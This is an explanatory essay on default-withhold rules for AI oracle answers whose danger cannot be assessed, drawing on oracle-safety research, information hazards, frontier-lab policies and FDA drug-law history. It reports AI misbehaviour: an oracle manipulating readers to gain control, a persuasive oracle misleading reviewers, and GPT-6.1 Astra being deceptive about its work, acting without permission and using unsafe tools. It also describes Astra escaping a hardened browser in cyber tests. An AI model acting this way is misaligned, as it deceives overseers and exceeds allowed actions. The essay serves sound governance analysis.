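# Withholding AI answers whose danger cannot be assessed: how the rule works, what it costs and how to run it

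## What a default-withhold rule is and when it decides the outcome

A default-withhold rule applies to answers from an artificial intelligence (AI) that may know more than the people who check its work. A reviewer examines each answer before it leaves a restricted setting, releasing those found safe and withholding those found dangerous. If the reviewer cannot establish either, the rule withholds the answer until someone shows that it is safe. A default-release rule would release the same answer unless someone showed that it was dangerous. Regulators of drugs and chemicals, and officials who guard state secrets, faced much the same choice long before AI.

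The choice is hard because new knowledge can make an answer both valuable and difficult to check. Reviewers could easily supervise a system that only repeated established science, but it would produce no new cures.

### Oracles, hazardous answers and reviewers

Researchers use the word "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe an oracle as able to affect the outside world only through a single output channel. An AI agent that can browse the web, run programs or send messages is not an oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

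Part of the danger comes from goals that an oracle might have. A very capable one could use its answers to manipulate readers into giving it more control. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a design, the counterfactual oracle, that removes this incentive. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, nobody reads the answer, and an automated system waits until the correct answer is known and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle gets no reward, so it has nothing to gain from influencing its readers. This design does not address the content of the answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* notes that owners could use an oracle destructively and that its answers "might in themselves be dangerous".

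In one invented case, doctors ask an oracle for a treatment for a fatal cancer, and it returns a molecule, a method of making it and an explanation that rests on biology nobody has worked out. The molecule may cure the cancer, but it may also injure patients ten years later, or a small change to the recipe may yield a poison. In another, engineers ask for a cheap source of electricity and receive a complete design for an energy device, based on physics they cannot reproduce. The device may power a city, but the design may also show readers how to release the same energy all at once.

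Some of these dangers are information hazards. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) introduced the term for a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough for a capable developer to work out the rest. Sometimes demonstrating that a thing is possible helps others to copy it. His definition covers an energy device that works as the oracle describes but doubles as a weapon. It fits poorly when a molecule does not do what the oracle claims, because the claim is false and Bostrom sets aside false information, such as the mistaken belief that a carcinogenic drug is safe. Reviewers who cannot follow an answer cannot tell in advance which kind of danger it poses, so a default-withhold rule has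 to cover both.

An oracle's own predictions might be used to screen its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a current design close to an oracle, a "Predictor" that estimates how probable statements are and is trained to have no stake in what its predictions bring about. A separate layer of software withholds a prediction if answering, compared with not answering, would raise the predicted chance of harm by more than a set threshold. But the paper's safety argument does not cover people's misuse of honest answers. The paper also leaves open whether the available data are good enough for the system to recognise the relevant hazards, and this is uncertain for new biology or new physics.

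The developer also cannot count on a version of the answer that helps only well-meaning readers. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, model a defender and an attacker whose interests are directly opposed and who both receive the oracle's advice. They prove that if the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, then an attacker with at least her computing ability, and enough to solve certain systems of linear equations, can always work out his. In one of their examples, a treasure lies in one of two places, and each player searches one place. A player who finds it alone gets 1, and otherwise each gets a half. Without advice, both expect a half. The defender's expectation rises to three quarters if the oracle tells only her where the treasure is, but returns to a half if it tells both players. The result applies more to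 the energy device than to the molecule, because the proof assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss, and a patient's recovery usually harms nobody.

So a reviewer, who may be one official or a panel, has to decide. For hazardous findings in AI research, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a committee of at least the study's principal investigator, a safety reviewer with no tie to the study and an outside expert in the field. Such a committee adds independence and a wider range of knowledge, but its members still won't understand the molecule if no human does.

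### Three classes of answer

A review can end in three ways. Reviewers certify an answer when they find, to a stated standard of proof, that releasing it is acceptably safe. They might certify the molecule if it is closely related to a drug that has been used for decades and passes the tests for that family of drugs. They show an answer to be hazardous when they can identify the harm, as when an engineer recognises a component of the energy device as the core of a known weapon. Every other answer is undetermined, and is called a held answer while the rule withholds it.

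An undetermined answer is different from an answer of moderate risk. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, observe that no bright line separates safe from hazardous biological information, and they describe a "fuzzy penumbra" of information with an intermediate degree of hazard. Reviewers may understand such information well enough to weigh its benefits against its risks, as when they know that a laboratory method helps vaccine makers a great deal and poisoners a little. With the oracle's molecule, they have nothing to weigh yet. Lewis and colleagues separately argue that uncertainty about the degree of hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard has larger consequences than overestimating it, and that any information that clarifies the hazard is therefore very valuable.

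Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, includes an early and very strict rule similar to the default-withhold rule. Its operators list outputs that they know, or strongly suspect, to be safe, and the oracle can choose only from that list. Any other output is excluded, even if it is harmless. Because the operators judge safety before the oracle answers, the list can never include a molecule that nobody has imagined. Under a default-withhold rule, the oracle may answer freely, and reviewers then judge what it has produced. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that two answers can each be safe alone but dangerous in combination. Under either arrangement, reviewers who judge answers one at a time may therefore approve all the parts of something they would have stopped as a whole.

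The number of undetermined answers depends on how much more the oracle knows than its reviewers. Better tests reduce that number, though perhaps never to zero. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for the related task of gatekeeping AI agents.

### A tally of 1,000 answers

In an invented example, an oracle gives 1,000 answers. The reviewers certify 700 and show 50 to be hazardous, all without error. The remaining 250 are undetermined. Of these, 10 are hazardous and 240 are harmless or beneficial, but the reviewers cannot tell which are which.

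| Answers | Number | Default-withhold | Default-release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified safe | 700 | go out | go out |
| Shown hazardous | 50 | stay back | stay back |
| Undetermined, in fact hazardous | 10 | stay back | go out (wrongful release) |
| Undetermined, in fact harmless | 240 | stay back (wrongful withholding) | go out |

The default makes no difference for 750 of the 1,000 answers, because the reviewers have reached a finding and follow it under either rule. Under default-withhold, they keep back the other 250. This prevents all 10 wrongful releases but causes 240 wrongful withholdings, in which the answer would have been harmless or beneficial. Under default-release, they release all 250, which causes the 10 wrongful releases and no wrongful withholdings. "Wrongful" describes only the outcome, so a reviewer who withholds a working cure because nobody could establish that it was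 safe has still followed the rule correctly.

In this example, there are 24 harmless answers for every hazardous one. That ratio alone does not show whether default-release is better, because answers differ enormously in how much good or harm they can do. One of the 10 hazardous answers might be the energy device, with a death toll that 24 useful answers could not make up for, but we cannot assume that any of the 10 is that bad.

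If the reviewers were wrong about 1 per cent of the answers they certified, 7 hazardous answers would go out under either rule. A default-withhold rule does not protect against reviewers confidently certifying a hazardous answer, and an oracle that gives persuasive explanations could lead them to do so. If the oracle moved so far ahead of its reviewers that 900 of its 1,000 answers were undetermined, the default, rather than the reviewers' judgment, would decide nine answers in ten.

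In practice, nobody knows the figures 10 and 240, and reviewers see 250 answers that look alike. Under default-release, people may learn which answers were hazardous from the damage they do. Under default-withhold, a harmless answer can be withheld for years without anyone learning that it was harmless. A case described by Lewis and colleagues suggests how this can happen. In 2013, researchers identified what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The journal agreed to publish their work without the toxin's genetic sequence being placed in a public database, which severely limited the number of research groups able to work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories received strains of the organism, their tests contradicted the earlier findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The discoverers believed they had good evidence of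 a hazard, so the case is not a pure example of an undetermined answer, but it shows how secrecy can delay the tests that would have corrected the belief.

### Burden of proof and standard of proof

Lawyers distinguish the burden of proof from the standard of proof. The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence, and it falls on the side that loses if nobody produces any. The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be before the burden counts as met. In a criminal trial in England or the United States, the prosecution carries the burden, and the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt.

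Under a default-withhold rule, whoever wants an answer released must provide evidence for releasing it. If the doctors provide no evidence about the molecule, it is withheld. A default-release rule instead puts the burden on those who want to stop the answer, so the design for the energy device is released if its critics provide no evidence. AI developers make the same kind of choice when they classify a model as dangerous as a precaution, because they cannot rule the danger out.

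The standard of proof can change while the burden of proof stays on the same side. Suppose the reviewers in the tally adopt a stricter standard for certifying answers, and 100 of the 700 certified answers no longer meet it. Those 100 become undetermined. Under default-withhold they are now held, which raises the number of held answers from 250 to 350. Under default-release they still go out, because undetermined answers are released anyway. The standard for showing a hazard affects release only under default-release, since default-withhold holds an answer even if it narrowly fails to count as hazardous. Release therefore depends only on the standard that applies to the side with the burden. For someone drafting a default-withhold rule, the definition that matters is what qualifies an answer for certification, because the definition of "hazardous" doesn't change which answers are released.

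### Bostrom's two responses

Bostrom ends *Information Hazards* with two attitudes and does not choose between them. The first takes the many harms of knowledge seriously. People who hold it would ask which areas of knowledge to support, which to leave alone and which perhaps to impede, and they would include outsiders in the discussion because scholars tend to favour their own field. The second stresses the great benefits of pursuing knowledge and the dangers of trying to curtail free inquiry. Its supporters can admit that true information sometimes does harm, as long as they maintain that people are better off on balance if they stay loyal to open inquiry. Bostrom suggests that the strongest reason for an uncompromising version of this view may itself be an information hazard, namely that convenient exceptions could wear away fragile norms of truth-seeking.

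A default-withhold rule reflects a narrow form of the first attitude. It closes no field of research, and it decides the outcome only when reviewers have reached no finding. Still, it shouldn't be adopted lightly, because, as Bostrom writes, ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater than those of knowledge. If the molecule is among the 240 harmless answers, withholding it means that patients will die of a disease their doctors could have treated.

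He also warns that policies to restrict information have historically often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's essay on secrecy and national security, which describes insiders who see publication as a threat because their power comes chiefly from access to classified information. The warning applies particularly to undetermined answers, because an outsider with the right clearance can check reviewers' reasons for calling an answer hazardous but has much less to check when they report only that they cannot tell. A developer who wanted to keep the energy device for itself could give the same report as an honest reviewer. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* raises a similar worry, that an exception for hazardous findings could become a cover for selective opacity. It proposes that the committee sign a statement for each restriction, explaining who could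 misuse the material, how, and at what scale. Reviewers who had shown a hazard could complete that statement, but for the molecule or the device they would have to leave most of it blank, so a default-withhold rule must require reviewers to record something else when they withhold an answer.

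## Writing the rule: what must be shown, by whom and how surely

A usable default-withhold rule has six clauses, which set out what someone must show before an answer is released, which evidence counts, who produces it, who decides, how sure the deciders must be, and what happens if nobody acts in time. If the drafters leave a clause vague, reviewers will have to settle it later, when people may be asking them to release an answer such as a promising cure.

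### The six clauses

The tables give a weak and a strong wording of each clause, first for the cancer molecule and then for the energy device. The numbers in them are invented.

| Molecule | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The molecule is safe. | Giving the recipe to cancer hospitals, for patients with no other treatment, is acceptably safe, counting late injury to patients and use of the recipe, or a close variant, as a poison. |
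| Evidence | Relevant scientific evidence. | Toxicity tests inside the restricted setting, and a search by chemists for poisonous variants. The oracle's explanation is not enough by itself. |
| Who produces it | Interested parties supply information. | The doctors who want the release supply the tests. If they supply none, the reviewers hold the answer. |
| Who decides | Senior staff review the case. | Three named reviewers decide, none of whom works for the hospitals or the developer. Each can refuse to certify. |
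| Standard of proof | The reviewers find the risk acceptable. | The reviewers have 95 per cent confidence that, of molecules like this one that pass the tests, at most 1 in 1,000 does serious harm. |
| Silence | The reviewers aim to decide promptly. | If the reviewers have not decided after 90 days, the answer stays held and the case passes to a named appeal panel. |

| Energy device | Weak wording | Strong wording |
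|---|---|---|
| Claim | The design poses no unacceptable risk. | Giving the design to one licensed power company is acceptably safe, counting accidents, sabotage and use of the design, or the physics behind it, in a weapon. |
| Evidence | Expert opinion. | Measurements on a small prototype inside the restricted setting, and a report by weapons physicists who tried to make it release its energy all at once. |
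| Who produces it | Critics set out their concerns. | The engineers who want the release supply the measurements and pay for the report. Critics may add evidence but do not have to. |
| Who decides | The developer's management decides. | A panel decides that includes a weapons physicist and nobody who would profit from the device. Each member can refuse to certify. |
| Standard of proof | The panel is reasonably confident. | The panel has 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 in 100,000 such designs would allow a mass killing. If no evidence can support that figure, the panel holds the design. |
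| Silence | The design goes out unless someone objects within 30 days. | If the panel has not decided after 180 days, the design stays held and the case passes to the energy regulator. |

The claim must specify a use and a recipient because safety depends on both. Patients who would otherwise die of cancer can reasonably accept a risk of injury ten years later, but people taking the same molecule for a headache cannot. The claim must also specify which harms count. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that one influential proposal for AI covers only catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Under that definition, reviewers could certify a molecule that killed several hundred patients.

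When an answer rests on unknown biology, no list of its possible harms will be complete, so the evidence has to include an open-ended search for harms not on the list. AI companies rarely promise one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

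The evidence must also be obtainable while the answer is held. Nobody could satisfy a rule that demanded ten years of patient records before release, because no patient receives a held molecule. Drug law avoids this problem by running trials in stages. Someone must also explain how the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a safety argument that gave evidence for its claim that an AI system posed no risk of novel cyberattack, but no reasoning to connect the two. A good result from a small prototype of the energy device shows little unless someone can explain why a full-sized one would behave the same way.

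A clause that asks critics to set out their concerns shifts the burden of proof onto them, even if the rest of the rule puts it on the engineers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe the opposite, approval regulation, in which a company must demonstrate safety before a regulator lets it market a product. They expect American courts to allow such a scheme for AI models. A government scheme that classified AI research as secret would have more trouble. Courts would treat it as a classic prior restraint (a ban on speech before publication) and presume it unconstitutional unless the government showed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. By definition, nobody can show that for an undetermined answer. So if a court saw an oracle's answers as research findings, the government could bear the burden of proof under an American law that withheld them. A developer's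 private rule avoids this difficulty because the First Amendment restrains only the state.

Stelling and colleagues found that companies often leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto, and that seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Giving each reviewer a veto, as the strong wordings do, makes wrongful release less likely but wrongful withholding more likely.

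The clause on silence determines the rule's real default, so a rule that releases the design when nobody objects is a default-release rule. OpenAI adopted a strict clause on silence in August 2026 for alerts about its AI models' behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary is false. That works well when a pause means losing a few hours of computing. But people may die every month that a cure is withheld, so the strong wordings also send an overdue case to someone else.

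### Why "no possible harm" cannot be the standard

If the rule required proof that an answer can do no harm, no answer would ever leave the restricted setting, because no amount of testing could supply that proof. A thousand patients may take a molecule without injury and the next may die, and even aspirin sometimes causes fatal bleeding. In the tally of 1,000 answers, all 700 certified answers would lose their certification. Reviewers would then hold 950 answers instead of 250, and the other 50 would remain withheld as hazardous.

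Safety engineers in other industries accept that some risk remains. Feakins and colleagues point out that a nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radiological spill. Its engineers first try to remove a hazard, then to reduce its likelihood or severity. They then document the remaining risk, called the residual risk, and a named person must either accept it or spend more to reduce it. In Britain the test is whether risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the person responsible may stop when the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

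This test is hard to apply to an undetermined answer. To weigh a precaution's burden against its benefit, reviewers need to know roughly how much risk it removes, and for the molecule they do not. Feakins and colleagues also note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. They offer the "reasonably practicable" test as a remedy, but an infinite harm would make any precaution look proportionate, so drafters would still have to assign a finite value to the worst outcome.

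The strong wordings instead state a tolerated error rate, the confidence reviewers need, and the kind of answer the rate covers. Suppose chemists follow up *n* molecules that passed the tests and find that none did serious harm. If the true rate of harm were *p* and the cases were independent, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*, and reviewers can then be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than *p*. Showing a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 molecules, none of which did serious harm. If the limit for energy devices were 1 in 100,000, the same test would take about 300,000 devices. Nobody has that many, so the panel must hold back the design unless someone finds another way to support the figure.

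The 3,000 molecules also have to resemble the new one. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed control system for generative AI, gives a formula for the doubt that arises when they may not. The system scores the harm that a response could enable from 0 to 1 and calculates an expected loss from past data. It then gives a weight *ε* to the possibility that the past data do not apply, and assumes the worst for that part:

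risk = (1 − *ε*) × expected loss + *ε* × worst loss

Two molecules might each have an expected loss of 0.001 and a worst loss of 1. For a close relative of a familiar drug, *ε* might be 0.01, giving a risk of about 0.011. For the oracle's molecule, *ε* might be 0.5, giving a risk of about 0.5. With a ceiling of 0.02, reviewers would release the first and hold the second, although the past data give the same estimate for both. If no available response meets the ceiling, the system chooses the least risky lawful one without changing the ceiling. The formula is only as reliable as the choice of *ε*, which requires somebody to judge how much a new answer differs from the old ones.

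Eslamimehr also shows why extra reviewers may add less than they seem to. Suppose three reviewers each miss 5 per cent of hazardous answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss about 1 hazardous answer in 8,000. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that something, such as a persuasive explanation from the oracle, misleads all of them together, the rate of joint misses may be just over 1 per cent. Adding reviewers of the same kind cannot bring the guaranteed rate below 1 per cent. A rule that allows only 1 wrongful release in 1,000 would need reviewers, or tests, that the same explanation could not mislead.

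### "Cannot rule out": the nearest rules in force

AI developers already act on dangers they cannot rule out, but their rules classify whole models rather than individual answers. When they put a model in a higher risk category as a precaution, they usually add protections and still release it.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy for models that pass a threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections, but the model did clearly better than its predecessor on key tests, and the company could no longer rule the need out. It tightened security around the model and added measures to stop it from assisting with such weapons. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had ruled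 out the need for still stronger protections, and that it might remove or adjust the new ones if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Ordinary use could not settle the question, because the protections blocked the help that would have revealed the capability, so Anthropic had to rely on continued testing.

OpenAI reasoned in the same way in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs. The *ChatGPT agent system card* rated it "High" for biological and chemical capability, although OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The rating activated safeguards that included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI later gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating and again said that it lacked definitive evidence.

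With GPT-6 Astra, the answer came within a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a "High" model needs safeguards before deployment, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development. OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent.

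By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, so the precaution of 7 August had been justified. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The company suspected that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in a browser component. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test. In other trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

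The cyber question was probably easier to settle than the biological one because testers could let Astra attack real software in a closed setting. A comparable biological test would have novices try to make a weapon. Drafters can expect testing to settle the doubt about some held answers, as it did with Astra. For others, as with ChatGPT agent, the doubt will last as long as nobody finds an acceptable test.

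OpenAI approved Astra for release while accepting some risk. In tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, the model refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI relied on other safeguards for the requests the model did not refuse, and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. It judged that its safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Path to Astra* does not give a minimum acceptable refusal rate, so an outsider cannot tell how close the decision was.

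Another OpenAI decision that August came closer to a true default-withhold rule. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it sought more evidence that its models behaved as intended. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved at the end of September, was different because tests had found faults. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), quotes the interview and calls the reasons compelling.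 The model is comparable to the 50 answers in the tally that were shown to be hazardous, and OpenAI would have had grounds to withhold it under either default.

These cases apply only partly to single answers. A developer can release a model and still take precautions by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Once the oracle's recipe is released, every reader gets the same instructions. A rule for answers will therefore have to require withholding in cases where a rule for models could require safeguards and allow release.

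### Safety cases

If the burden is on the developer, the developer needs a way to meet it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for AI typically rest on an argument from inability, control or alignment. For the energy device, an inability argument would be that no arrangement of its parts can release the energy all at once. A control argument would be that only one guarded plant will ever hold the design. An alignment argument would be that the oracle is honest and has told its users of every danger. The alignment argument is the weakest here, because an honest oracle may not have considered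 how somebody could misuse the design, and reviewers who cannot follow the physics cannot check for an omission.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as a "north star", since AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or reactors. Bu Shuqing's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the procedure. A second member of staff looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk, to which the training team must reply. The case then goes to a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run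 pauses automatically. If a new flaw undermines the case, a plan to pause all the affected runs is triggered.

This procedure supplies several of the six clauses. The team that wants to train bears the burden of proof, named people decide, and the run stops if no one responds. The standard of proof is the hardest clause to find. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. It added that the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. Stelling and colleagues had criticised this sort of wording in the policies of 2025, because outsiders cannot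 tell whether a company that says it "may" do something has broken its commitment.

Feakins and colleagues argue that most AI work on safety cases borrows the name but leaves out much of the method. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. AI safety cases have mostly argued, after development, that tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn that badly made cases can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the developer had already decided to do. They still want developers to use safety cases, but built on a proper study of hazards from the start.

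OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this criticism by moving the case back into training. The problem is worse for an oracle's answer because no engineer designed the molecule. There is no record of decisions that made it safe, so the doctors can offer only tests carried out afterwards. The record of how the developer trained and checked the oracle may add some evidence, but an honest, well-trained oracle can still produce a recipe with a poisonous variant. Reviewers should therefore expect a weaker case for an answer than for an aircraft, and tolerate less doubt about the tests.

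### When only one developer has the rule

A developer that withholds answers may lose ground to rivals that do not, and may then weaken its rule. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described this pressure in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She said that all the leading companies say they want to build AI the right way, but the question is whether the public can trust them to do so with a competitor close behind.

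Anthropic's policy has changed under this pressure. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) describes an earlier commitment not to release a model that the company found too risky until it had sufficient safeguards. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. According to Semafor, Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing development. The argument has some force, because if a company that is level with its rivals pauses, one of them may build the dangerous system instead.

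OpenAI's pauses later that year show that a company can hold back alone, though it may lose ground to rivals. Mowshowitz noted that shelving GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic ahead, and suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new top model until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Like Anthropic's revised policy, his suggestion calls for restraint only while the company leads.

Drafters should keep that condition out of the standard of proof. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that standards could then fall across the industry. If a rival has already published an energy device, releasing a second design may add little harm, and reviewers can count that as evidence about the effect of release, but the rival's publication does not make the device any less likely to explode. If a developer wants to release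 an answer for competitive reasons alone, the rule should require a separate exception, with a named person who decides and a written record that the answer was still undetermined.

The other remedy is to bind every developer. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Such a law may also encourage companies to write weak clauses, which are harder to break. OpenAI has since proposed shared rules that would require every developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing successive capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (1 December 2026), the company argued that a lab that holds back on its own can fall behind. The company did not specify the first threshold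 or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

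## Putting the burden on the applicant: the example of drug law

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must first persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. If the FDA cannot tell whether the drug meets both requirements, the company may not sell it. This is close to a default-withhold rule. The rule was weaker until 1962, so economists have been able to estimate what the change cost.

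### How Congress moved the default

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. According to the FDA's history of the Act, a manufacturer now had to prove that a drug was safe before selling it.

The Act required manufacturers to produce evidence of safety, but it was not a default-withhold rule, because a drug could go on sale if the FDA's reviewers had reached no view by the deadline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas explain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that the FDA had 60 days to reject a drug, after which the manufacturer was automatically free to sell it. The FDA could extend this period, and Peltzman (1973) gives the legal maximum as 180 days in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*.

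The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 reversed this. Applications no longer took effect automatically. The FDA had 180 days to evaluate each one, and nobody could market the drug until the agency approved it. Manufacturers also had to show that a drug worked, with "substantial evidence" from what the FDA describes as adequate and well-controlled clinical studies by qualified experts. Before testing a drug on people, they had to send the agency their animal test results and a trial plan.

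In one law, Congress therefore changed the default, required companies to prove effectiveness too, and took control of testing. A default-withhold rule needs only the first change, so the law's measured costs are probably higher than the costs of such a rule alone.

### What thalidomide does and does not prove

Congress might not have acted without thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in other countries took for nausea. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, it caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, and about 20,000 Americans had taken it in an unregulated clinical trial by 1962. The FDA identified 17 cases of birth defects linked to the drug in the United States. There were so few because Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the company's application to sell the drug incomplete and asking for more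 evidence. Reports of birth defects arrived from abroad before the company could satisfy her.

Thalidomide is a weaker argument for the 1962 law than its fame suggests. As Peltzman points out, the FDA kept the drug off the market under the old law. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, adds that the FDA was still reviewing the drug when the harm came to light and might eventually have approved it. It quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who argue that the 1962 requirements would not have kept thalidomide out. They may well be right about the science. Rats and mice tolerate thalidomide much better than people do, so animal tests could have missed the danger.

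But the old law protected Americans only as long as Kelsey kept raising objections in time. A slower or less stubborn reviewer would have let the drug go on sale. Under the 1962 law, it would have stayed off the market even if the reviewer had done nothing.

The delay was useful because it gave doctors in West Germany and Australia, whose patients were already taking the drug, time to link it to the deformities. If every country withholds an oracle's molecule, no patients will be taking it, and reviewers will learn nothing just by waiting.

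### One drug, step by step

Suppose a company discovers a cancer drug by ordinary research. It has to take the drug through these steps.

| Step | What the company has to show | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | The drug is safe enough to try on people. | The company, often building on publicly funded research |
| Permission for human trials | The animal results support the trial plan. The trial may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. | The company prepares the plan, and the FDA reviews it. |
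| Phase 1 trial | A small group can tolerate the drug as doctors raise the dose. | The company |
| Phase 2 trial | The drug seems to work in up to a few hundred patients. | The company |
| Phase 3 trial | The drug works in a larger group, usually in comparison with a placebo or an existing treatment. | The company |
| Application to sell | The whole file shows safety and effectiveness. If the FDA does not approve the drug, it stays off the market. | The company usually pays a fee of more than $4 million, and taxpayers cover part of the review. |
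| After approval | The drug remains acceptably safe in ordinary use. | The company collects reports of harm and pays for any further trials that the FDA requires. |

The default of 1938 still applies at the second step, where the trial can begin if the FDA does not respond. This is tolerable because the trial exposes a few consenting volunteers to small doses, and the FDA can stop it at any time. At the application stage, when a mistake could reach millions of people, the drug cannot be sold if the FDA does not respond.

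The company pays for almost all the evidence because it hopes to earn the money back. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of developing a new drug rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million between 1962 and 1972. They also report that fewer than one in ten compounds entering human trials became products by the 1970s, compared with one in three in the 1950s. Companies accept those odds because a patent lets them charge a high price for the drugs that succeed. If nobody can patent a molecule, there may never be anyone willing to pay for its trials, however good the molecule is.

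### What the 1962 law cost

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, counted "new chemical entities", drugs containing a compound that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

The number might have fallen without the law, so Peltzman estimated how many drugs companies would otherwise have introduced. He assumed that they want to have a certain total number of drugs on the market, *N*\*, which depends on how many prescriptions people fill and how much they spend on doctors. Each year, companies close a fraction *k* of the gap between that total and the number already available, *N*:

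new drugs = *k* × (*N*\* − *N*)

Fitting this model to the years 1948 to 1962, he estimated *k* at about two thirds. Given the actual prescriptions and spending for later years, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year. Companies introduced about 25 fewer, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

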